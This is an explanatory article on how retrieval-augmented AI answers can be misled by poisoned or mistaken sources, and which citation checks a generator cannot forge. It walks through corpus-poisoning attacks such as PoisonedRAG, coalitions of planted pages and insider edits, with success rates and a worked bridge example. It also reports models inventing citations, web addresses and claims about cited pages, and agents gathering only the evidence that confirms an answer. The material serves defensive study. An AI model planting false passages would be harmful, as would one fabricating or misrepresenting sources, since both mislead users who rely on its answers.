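# Corroboration signals for retrieval-augmented answers that the generator cannot fabricate

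## Retrieval-augmented answers, poisoned sources and signals the generator does not write

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes its answer from them. A language model working alone can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements. RAG helps with both problems, and the operator can update the documents without retraining the model. AI summaries in web search and many customer-support assistants use RAG.

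Retrieved documents can greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered 42.3% correctly with no documents, 98.6% with accurate reference articles, and about 27% when the articles stated wrong answers. An answer based on a false article reads just like one based on a true article, so readers need evidence from outside the answer to tell them apart.

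### From corpus to citation

A RAG system starts with a corpus, the collection of documents it can search: a company's manuals, say, or a crawl of the web. Software usually cuts each document into short passages. A retriever then turns the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, and ranks the passages by their closeness to the question. The k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, go on to the next stage. Experiments often use five. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step as

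$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the documents, $E$ is the encoder that produces the vectors and $\sigma$ is the similarity score. Nothing in the formula measures truth. A passage ranks high because it is about the right thing. Many production systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list, but a reranker also scores relevance.

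Last comes the generator, the language model that writes the answer:

$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

with $P$ standing for the operator's instructions. Those instructions may ask for citations, in which case the generator adds a passage number, or a title and a quotation, after each claim. In the plainest design these citations are simply more output. The generator writes them by the same process as the sentence before them, and no other component checks that the cited passage had anything to do with the claim.

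### Confidence, self-checks and self-written citations

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters give a percentage confidence with each answer. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, took the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Each model averaged above 0.4 across four question sets, so its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average.

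The same researchers then gave two of the models one correct passage and two that contradicted it. Stated confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, while calibration error rose by roughly a third. Adding irrelevant passages raised confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports slightly more encouraging results. Confidence did respond when none of the passages helped, becoming more scattered, but calibration still got worse.

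Larger models may well be better calibrated, but this gives only limited protection against poisoning. When three of five passages agree on a false answer, even a careful reader has fairly good grounds for believing it.

Operators also ask the model whether its own answer is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They computed a "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, so a checker that accepts at random scores zero. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking the work of a different model family. More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own work.

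In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models check answers about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing the original answer did not help much, because in 79.0% of the wrong cases it produced the same error or a compatible one.

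The evidence is more mixed for stronger models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded solutions to hard open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest at catching errors in its own solutions, but all three found errors by Claude Sonnet 4 easiest to spot, so the strength of the model that wrote the solution matters as well as its identity. The plausibility of the wrong answer also matters. In an experiment from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged wrong answers that it had not produced. It switched to a different answer on 99% of trials when the wrong answer was unrelated to the question, but on only 75% when the wrong answer was hard to reject, as a planted passage's answer is meant to be.

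None of these checking experiments involved retrieval. Retrieval makes self-checking even weaker, because the model rereads the same passages that misled it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that prompted self-correction is unreliable without external feedback.

A citation that the generator writes itself adds even less on its own, because the generator can invent a plausible title and quotation for a document that does not exist. Someone has to look for the document to find out whether it exists.

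### What counts as an external signal

Evidence about an answer is an external signal if something other than the generator computes it from material the generator did not write. The computation may also use the answer itself, but only as the claim being tested.

A program that searches a stored copy of the source for the quoted sentence meets both conditions. Asking the generator to count how many passages agree does not, because the count is generated text even though the passages are real. A separate model that rates how convincing the answer sounds also falls short, because its only input is the generator's prose.

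The definition has a gap when the generator also runs the search. In many newer systems, the model is an agent that writes its own queries, picks which results to open and decides when to stop. Such an agent can search for pages that favour one answer, open three of them and finish. The pages are real and the quotations exact, but an outside program that counts agreement among the pages will report that they are unanimous because the agent selected them that way. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a query that already contains the expected answer may be enough.

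So for agents, it matters who chose the evidence as well as who wrote it. An operator can have a separate component write the queries, or at least log the queries and the results the agent passed over. Otherwise, even a sound check applies only to the sample the agent chose.

### PoisonedRAG

Corpus poisoning means placing false documents where the retriever will find them, to change answers. Tran and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection, in which the planted document carries instructions instead of false evidence, and from backdoors, which have no effect until a particular trigger appears. The usual starting point is the attack described in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024).

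In the attack Zou and colleagues studied, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and can add a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the generator, and in the stricter "black-box" setting has no access to the retriever either. To succeed, a planted text must rank among the top-k retrieved texts and then cause the generator to give the wrong answer. The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO), with corpora of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, the researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five.

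Clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when no attack is present, was 70%, 80% and 83% on the three collections with Google's PaLM 2 as generator. Attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, was 97%, 99% and 91% in the black-box setting. Across all eight generators, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, it ranged from 88% to 99%. The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, so an operator who monitored only general accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

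Five planted texts in a top-5 can fill the whole context, which makes the headline figure less surprising than it sounds. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, and these results are more informative:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
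| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

*Attack success rate in the black-box setting, PaLM 2 as generator.*

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The top row, where one planted passage in five succeeded about half the time, can be consistent with this claim, because a single planted text outnumbers the correct ones if the other four are on topic but don't contain the answer. Retrieving more passages weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

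Simple filters did poorly. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted texts differed in wording. Filters that look for unnatural text give mixed results. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a fluency threshold computed with GPT-2, an old, small model, missed all of the original Natural Questions passages but caught about 94% of similar texts the researchers generated for a medical corpus.

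The 90% figure is now partly out of date. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that PoisonedRAG and other early attacks weaken substantially once a system cuts pages into chunks and reranks them, as most production systems do, but that an attack designed for those stages holds up much better. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, report average success rates of 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a newer attack. Both models are recent, but they are among their makers' smaller ones.

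Attack success rates also depend on how studies define success. Most count any output that contains the attacker's answer, even in a sentence that rejects it. For the original attack this made little difference. On Natural Questions, string matching gave a success rate of 97% for GPT-4, and human readers gave 92%. The definition matters more when outputs dispute the retrieved passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs, but a second model acting as judge classified only 35 as endorsing it. With TrustRAG, a published defence, switched on, the string count was still 60 but the judge's count fell to 11, so string matching missed a reduction of about two thirds in successful attacks.

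*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a different defence and reports similarly odd results. In one setting, GPT-5 has an attack success rate of 13% and an accuracy of 99%. These sum to more than 100%, so some answers must have contained both the right string and the wrong one.

### False pages without an attacker

Many false pages involve no attacker. A policy page goes out of date, a clerk types the wrong figure, or a satirical article loses its satire label when software splits it into passages. Some topics, known as data voids, have almost no reliable pages.

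Yang and colleagues tested errors of this ordinary kind by having Claude 3 Haiku write articles that imitate stale or mis-entered content. They put 700 questions to five models. With clean articles, all five scored between 98.6% and 100%. When every retrieved article stated a wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 75%, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 to about half, Qwen3-32B to about 30% and Llama 3.1 8B to about 27%. Every model did worse than it had with no documents. Irrelevant filler lowered accuracy by at most about five points on average. The harm comes from fluent, on-topic falsehoods, which don't have to be optimised to cause it.

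The errors were synthetic and the questions multiple-choice, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real company wiki. The ranking of models is still useful. Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 when neither had documents, 83.1% to 78.6%, but did far worse with false ones. A model's general knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists bad sources.

The difference between a planted page and a mistaken one matters to anyone designing a check. Planted pages may leave traces of coordination, such as several new passages that all support the same answer. An outdated page, which was once accurate, leaves no such traces and sits on the right site under a reputable publisher.

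### Four possible forgers

How hard a signal is to forge depends on who is trying to forge it. The four possible forgers control different things.

The generator can fabricate anything in its output, including a title, a quotation or a confidence figure, but it cannot add a sentence to someone else's web page.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, treat an attacker who controls a single document as the realistic threat. This person edits one public paragraph, gets one page indexed or changes one entry in an internal knowledge base, with no access to the rest of the system. They limited the planted text to 100 words and tested it on eight models from four vendors. Results varied a great deal by model. On Mistral-7B, their attack beat four earlier single-document attacks on all three question sets, but rival attacks did better on some other models.

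A coalition of pages is a set of documents that support one another. They may come from several people or from one person with several websites. Passages from one origin that look like separate sources are called Sybil passages. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* notes that attacks in the literature range from many planted documents per question, as in a coalition, to just one. Planting several passages can make them somewhat easier to detect. Jiao and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by similarity of meaning, and all the planted ones fell into a single group in 862 of 900 cases.

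An insider with publishing rights controls an account that other people and programs already trust, such as an employee's login to the company wiki. Zou and colleagues list the insider as one way into a private corpus, alongside malicious Wikipedia edits and purpose-built websites. An insider may need to publish only one page, and everything about that page except its content is authentic.

A signal that the generator cannot fake may still be easy for other parties to manipulate. If a program checks that the quoted words appear in the cited page, the generator cannot fake a pass, but the page's writer passes automatically because they wrote the words. Taking the majority answer among the passages hinders the writer of one page, but a coalition can supply the majority. A digital signature stops outsiders from publishing under a trusted name, however many pages they own, but does not stop an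 insider who holds the key.

### A running example: the bridge question

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Tarn Street Bridge opened. The true answer is 1931. The retriever returns five passages, three of them planted. The planted passages read like a local history page, a travel guide and a note for engineers, and all give 1937 in different wording. The other two, from a council archive and an old newspaper, give 1931.

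The generator answers 1937, reports 95% confidence, and quotes the travel guide. This result is likely, at least with a model of PaLM 2's generation. In Zou and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2, planting three of the five passages produced the attacker's answer 78% to 84% of the time. If the operator asks the model to check its answer, it rereads the same five passages and finds three for 1937 and two against. A duplicate filter removes none of the passages, and a majority vote still returns 1937.

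The operator sees five unlabeled passages. The three that give 1937 could come from three people, from one person with three websites, or from honest authors who all copied the same misprint. The travel guide page exists and the quotation matches it word for word, so the generator has invented nothing.

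## Whether the cited source exists and contains the quoted words

A program can check whether a citation leads to a real item, whether the system fetched that item while answering, and whether the quoted words occur in it, all without judging any argument. These checks take little compute and work well against a generator that makes things up, but they offer almost no protection against someone who publishes a false page.

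### Invented addresses

With a closed corpus, an operator can rule out invented addresses by having the generator cite passages by number. Ordinary software then replaces each number with the stored title and address. If the generator cites passage 7 but received only five, the software finds nothing to insert and drops the citation. The generator can still cite the wrong passage.

Products that search the open web often let the model write a source's address the same way it writes any other text. The reader can't tell whether the model copied the address from a search result or made it up from patterns it learned from other addresses on that site.

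Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses from answers to 100 research questions. The answers came from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems with web search. The researchers requested each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as hallucinated if the archive held no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. The hallucinated share ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. All of these are older models by now.

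The two deep research agents had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems, so deep research itself is probably not the problem.

The dead addresses also hint at where they came from. For four OpenAI search models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models were writing addresses from memory. For the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent, more than half of the dead addresses had once been real pages, which looks more like search over an index with some out-of-date entries.

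Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. However, they count a real page as invented if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never archived it, which raises the rates. A dead link alone is also weak evidence of invention. In a separate test with three newer models, the researchers collected 168,021 addresses from the search tools' own result lists, and 4.2% to 9.4% were dead, depending on the model.

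### References from memory

Fabrication is far more common when models have no retrieval. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Naboulsi then put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using four prompts. A third of the questions were designed to have no correct citation, which raises the fabrication rate. The answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked them up in five databases and labelled 21.7% real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable.

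Those percentages are less reliable than they look. On 50 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the lookup agreed with the labels only 46% of the time, because it could not tell a work that doesn't exist from one that the databases don't cover. A language model with web search then re-examined the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed, and judged about 43% of them real. A hand check of 20 citations that the lookup had labelled real found that only 12 were.

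The most useful result for an operator is that, in models trained beyond the raw text-prediction stage, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%. Telling a model to cite sources when it has none seems to make it more likely to invent them.

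Commercial models have the same problem. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten of them, many of them their makers' smaller models, for references, again without retrieval. The share of references missing from three scholarly databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 references from four models and could confirm at most 47.5% for any combination of model and prompt. When they restricted the publication years, the confirmed share for Claude Sonnet fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Almost all of its references still had a year in the permitted range, so a format check would have found little wrong.

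It is risky to compare rates across these studies, because they define a match differently. Zhao and colleagues score each reference against the closest database record:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. A reference counts as existing if it scores at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and as "unresolved" in between. If a model gives a real title, year and journal but another paper's authors, the reference scores 0.80 and is unresolved. Naser weights title at 0.6 and authors and year at 0.2 each, and accepts any score of at least 0.80, so the same reference passes. It counts as a fabrication under the rules Naboulsi gave the judging model.

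### Fetch logs and repairs

A model can cite a real address it remembers from training without having opened the page for this question. A fetch log, kept by the software that downloads pages, can show whether the page was opened. It records each address the software requested and what came back. If a cited address isn't in the log, the system did not read that page for this answer, and the software can remove the citation. An operator who applies this rule to every answer gets most of the benefit of a closed corpus while still using the open web.

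Rao and colleagues recommend limiting citations to visited pages, but they haven't tested the idea. They suspect that OpenAI's agent works roughly this way, which would explain its low rate, but they had no access to its internals.

A useful log keeps the text of each page, because pages change and quotations must be checked against the version that the generator received. It also separates pages that the system opened from pages that only appeared in search results. Even a complete log shows only that the text was available to the generator, which may not have used it.

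Existence checks can also repair citations. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that tests web addresses, and let them revise their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Having software delete failed citations is safer than leaving the decision to the generator.

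### Quotation as a design

When an answer includes a quotation, a checker can look for one sentence instead of assessing a whole page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described an early system built around this idea, DeepMind's GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained a 280-billion-parameter model to write a claim, a document title and a quotation in a fixed format, with markers that let software separate the parts. After a short round of training, about 75% of the quotations were exact copies. To fix the rest, they restricted the model's output so that inside a quotation it could produce only text that matched the document.

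Restricting quotations to text in the document makes misquotation impossible, but it makes the check uninformative because every quotation passes, even when the model would otherwise have written something that isn't in the document. An operator who lets the model quote freely and checks afterwards learns something from each failure.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried quotation without retrieval. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to reproduce passages of Wikipedia that it memorised during its original training. To test for copying, they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that reports whether a string belongs to a large collection. It occasionally reports a string that isn't there but never misses one that is. The score for an answer $x$ against a trusted corpus $C$ is

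$$\mathrm{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{25-character strings in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all 25-character strings in } x}$$

The researchers sampled several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer those with higher scores. On the Natural Questions dataset, the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Its answers to a separate set of trick questions also became somewhat more truthful.

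Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats many short matches like a few long ones. This matters a good deal for facts such as dates. Suppose the trusted corpus contains "The Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1931." and the model writes "The Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1937." The model's sentence has 38 characters, so it contains 14 overlapping strings of 25 characters. Only the last two include the wrong digit, so the false sentence scores 12 out of 14, or 86%.

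### Matching quotations that leave words out

Requiring the whole quotation to match would catch the wrong digit, but it would also reject quotations that had been legitimately shortened. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with *GRACE*, a set of 1,915 legal questions and answers based on Canadian federal law. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers used string matching to confirm that the quotations came from the statutes. They found that the answering model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, as a lawyer would.

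For example, a quotation from a law on foreign buyers of housing begins "non-Canadian means", uses an ellipsis to omit a paragraph about individuals, and then gives paragraph (b) of the definition, which covers corporations set up under foreign law. A plain substring check searches the statute for the whole string, including the dots, finds no match, and reports the quotation as fabricated.

Xu and colleagues therefore try a series of progressively looser matches:

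| Tier | What the software accepts | The shortened definition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The identical string | Fails |
| Normalised | The same string after tidying spaces and emphasis marks | Fails |
| Cleaned | The same string after also removing quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | Fails |
| Assembled | Separate fragments that each occur word for word | Passes |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | Not needed |
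| Unsupported | None of the above | Not needed |

They discarded any question with a quotation in the bottom two tiers.

Xu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the dataset and tested it on 195 new questions. When the model was given the statute, 68.9% of its quotations matched exactly or after tidying spaces, and 80.2% matched once the software allowed for reformatting and omissions. A strict check would therefore have rejected about one in nine of all the quotations even though the looser tiers could trace them to the statute. The remaining fifth were mostly untraceable, even though the model had the text. Without the statute, 83.2% were untraceable. Larger models presumably copy more accurately.

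Accepting assembled quotations risks approving one that misrepresents the source. If an archive page reads "The bridge opened in 1931. The footpath reopened in 1937", a generator could quote it as "The bridge opened in … 1937", and both fragments would match. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring the fragments to appear in order and close together, and by showing readers the omitted words.

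### Real sources that fail and bad sources that pass

A lookup often fails because of a problem with the database. When Naser had a second model search the web for 75 of the references classed as hallucinated, eight turned out to be real. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 that they couldn't decide. Some kinds of source are more likely to be missed than others. Scholarly indexes do not cover US case law, and many publishers block automated requests. Rao and colleagues found that their program was blocked at up to 17% of the web addresses one model gave, but when they retried a sample in a real browser, nearly all belonged to working sites. A checker that reports "not found" as "fake" will most often be wrong about court opinions, paywalled medical papers and obscure work. It should have a third result for sources it cannot reach.

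A successful lookup can also mislead. Rao and colleagues recount an early case in which ChatGPT supplied five medical references whose titles were invented and whose index numbers belonged to unrelated papers. Checking only the numbers would have passed all five. Comparing the title with the record catches this mismatch, but a generator can also cite a real paper, with every detail correct, that is irrelevant to the claim. That citation passes the lookup, and any sentence copied from the paper passes the quotation check. Catching this requires a test of whether the passage supports the claim.

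Even an accurate, relevant quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page reporting the company's slogan. Human raters judged 59.3% of its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, to be both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% to be truthful and informative.

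The planted travel guide in the bridge example passes every check. It is a real page that contains the quoted words, and the fetch log lists it because the retriever ranked it in the top five. The software compares the answer with the page and finds that they agree, because the error is in the page itself. A closed corpus doesn't help if the forger has added a page to it, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

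Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite relied on whatever Google Search returned. They doubted that a list of approved sites would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every question.

Requiring a quotation for every answer may even help the forger. Menick and colleagues observed that if no page says Red Bull can't make wings grow, a system that must quote cannot support the true answer. Something similar could happen with the bridge. The forger can write a short, quotable sentence giving 1937, while the council archive might record 1931 only in a scanned table of works, so the system would have a quotation only for the false date.

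## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A passage supports a claim if a person who believed every word of it, and relied on no other knowledge, would have to accept the claim. A true claim can therefore lack support. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) treats a claim as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it, even if the claim is true. A mistaken page can also fully support a false claim.

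*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations from clinical guidelines, sensibly lets its AI judge use the user's question to work out what a claim refers to, but not as evidence for the claim. For example, a question about a bridge can show what "it" means in "It opened in 1931", but a date mentioned in the question would not be evidence that the bridge opened that year.

Topical relevance is a much weaker relation than support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The cited textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining them as infinite sums. Retrievers select passages for relevance, so a relevance test will pass most citations in a RAG answer, including many that don't support their claims.

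### From an answer to two scores

An automatic support checker, or verifier, first splits the answer into claims, most simply by treating each sentence as one claim. Splitting helps because one wrong detail is easy to miss in a long text that is mostly right. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checking system that they sell, which combines several models and reads multi-sentence summaries one sentence at a time. On summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. But splitting can remove context that a claim needs. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found benchmark items such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is.

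The verifier then pairs each claim with its cited passages and uses an entailment model to check whether the passages imply the claim. Some entailment models are small and trained only for this task, but a general language model can also do it when prompted for a yes-or-no answer.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned these verdicts into two scores for its benchmark, ALCE. Let $s$ be a sentence, $C$ the set of passages it cites, and $\phi(P, s)$ the entailment verdict, which is 1 if the passages $P$ together imply $s$ and 0 if they don't. A sentence's citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C, s) = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

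Citation precision looks for citations that do no work. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if it isn't irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

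Here is an invented three-sentence answer about the bridge:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1931. | A gives the year; B is about repainting | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| It was 90 metres long and cost £40,000. | C gives only the length; D gives only the cost | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| It replaced a ferry. | E describes the ferry but not the bridge | 0 | E: 0 |

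Passages C and D both count because the second sentence needs each of them. Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The precision rule would count C and D as irrelevant if the second sentence also cited a passage F that gave both the length and the cost, even though C and D each support half of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

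A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying out the top passage and citing it, so ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately. In one experiment, the researchers sampled four answers per question from a 2023 ChatGPT model and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% but left correctness almost unchanged, going from 40.4% to 40.2%.

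### Checking during generation

ALCE scores finished answers. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, run the same kind of check while the system is still writing. Their method has three stages:

1. The generator drafts an answer from all five retrieved passages. An entailment model called TRUE checks each sentence against the passages it cites, and the software deletes the sentences that fail.
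2. The generator takes each passage separately, decides whether it helps, and if so answers from that passage alone. TRUE checks these sentences too, and the software labels each one that passes with its source.
3. The generator merges the surviving sentences into a final answer, removing repetition and keeping the citations.

No check follows the last stage, so an error that the generator introduces while merging would get through.

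Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four question sets. Compared with prompting the model to cite, VeriCite raised average citation F1 (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, to between 50 and 59 out of 100. Average correctness changed by less than a point for every model, though correctness fell for all five on open-ended "how" and "why" questions.

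Removing the entailment checks from Llama 3 8B's run on ASQA lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but barely changed correctness, which went from 41.63% to 41.59%. The citation gain from the checks may be somewhat inflated, because ALCE's standard scores also come from TRUE, and a system that filters with TRUE will do well when scored with it.

### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers on human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In mid-November 2026 the best published system averaged 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, effectively a tie. Their system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, so it missed nearly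 a quarter of those. The leading systems score about 90% on one dataset but only about 60% on another, which consists of answers to experts' questions.

Two checkers with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they approve unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims from the same benchmark to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, but Astra approved 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev approved 23.2%. An operator who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims should look at that rate first. Astra might do better if it were free to reason, since the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning and it mostly did none.

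Some apparent errors are faults in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. One item was ambiguous because it was unclear whether a checker may use the fact that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After the researchers corrected or removed these items, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100. The true score is probably a bit lower, because people reviewed only items where at least one model's answer differed from the label, so wrong labels that matched every model's answer stayed in.

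Deliberately misleading citations are harder to check. Leung and colleagues built a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, in which fewer than one citation in five supported its claim. Eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the supported claims with F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75. The differences were too small to show that any one model was best.

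### "Is this Citation on Point?"

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests how well models tell support from topical overlap. Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court decision, so changing the page can make a citation wrong without changing its subject. Verma took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and kept those that offered a case as direct support for a legal claim. A model received the paragraph containing the citation, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if no page was given. It had to decide whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

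Genuine citations served as the correct examples. Verma made false ones at three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** a citation to an unrelated case replaces the original.
- **Medium:** the replacement is another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs lacked the surrounding text for this.
- **Hard:** the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

Three legal analysts labelled a small sample without seeing the intended answers, and their labels matched those answers 84% to 88% of the time. A few of the altered citations may therefore still support their claims, which would make the models look slightly worse than they are.

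Across fourteen model configurations, the models caught 93% to 100% of the easy cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the hard cases in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These are five of the fourteen:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | False alarms | Hard (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
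| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

*Share of altered citations caught, and share of genuine citations wrongly rejected. The first four columns of figures are for court opinions.*

GPT-4o's high score on the hard cases is misleading because the model also rejected a third of the good citations in opinions and half of those in briefs.

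Verma then read the hard cases that GPT-5 had wrongly accepted. In one, a lawyer cites a securities case about a casino for the principle that courts must read statements in context. The altered citation points to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context that isn't there. About two thirds of the errors included an invented statement of this kind. The cited pages were about the right dispute and often the right area of law, and GPT-5 accepted them on that basis. Its explanations would mislead a lawyer who read them without opening the page.

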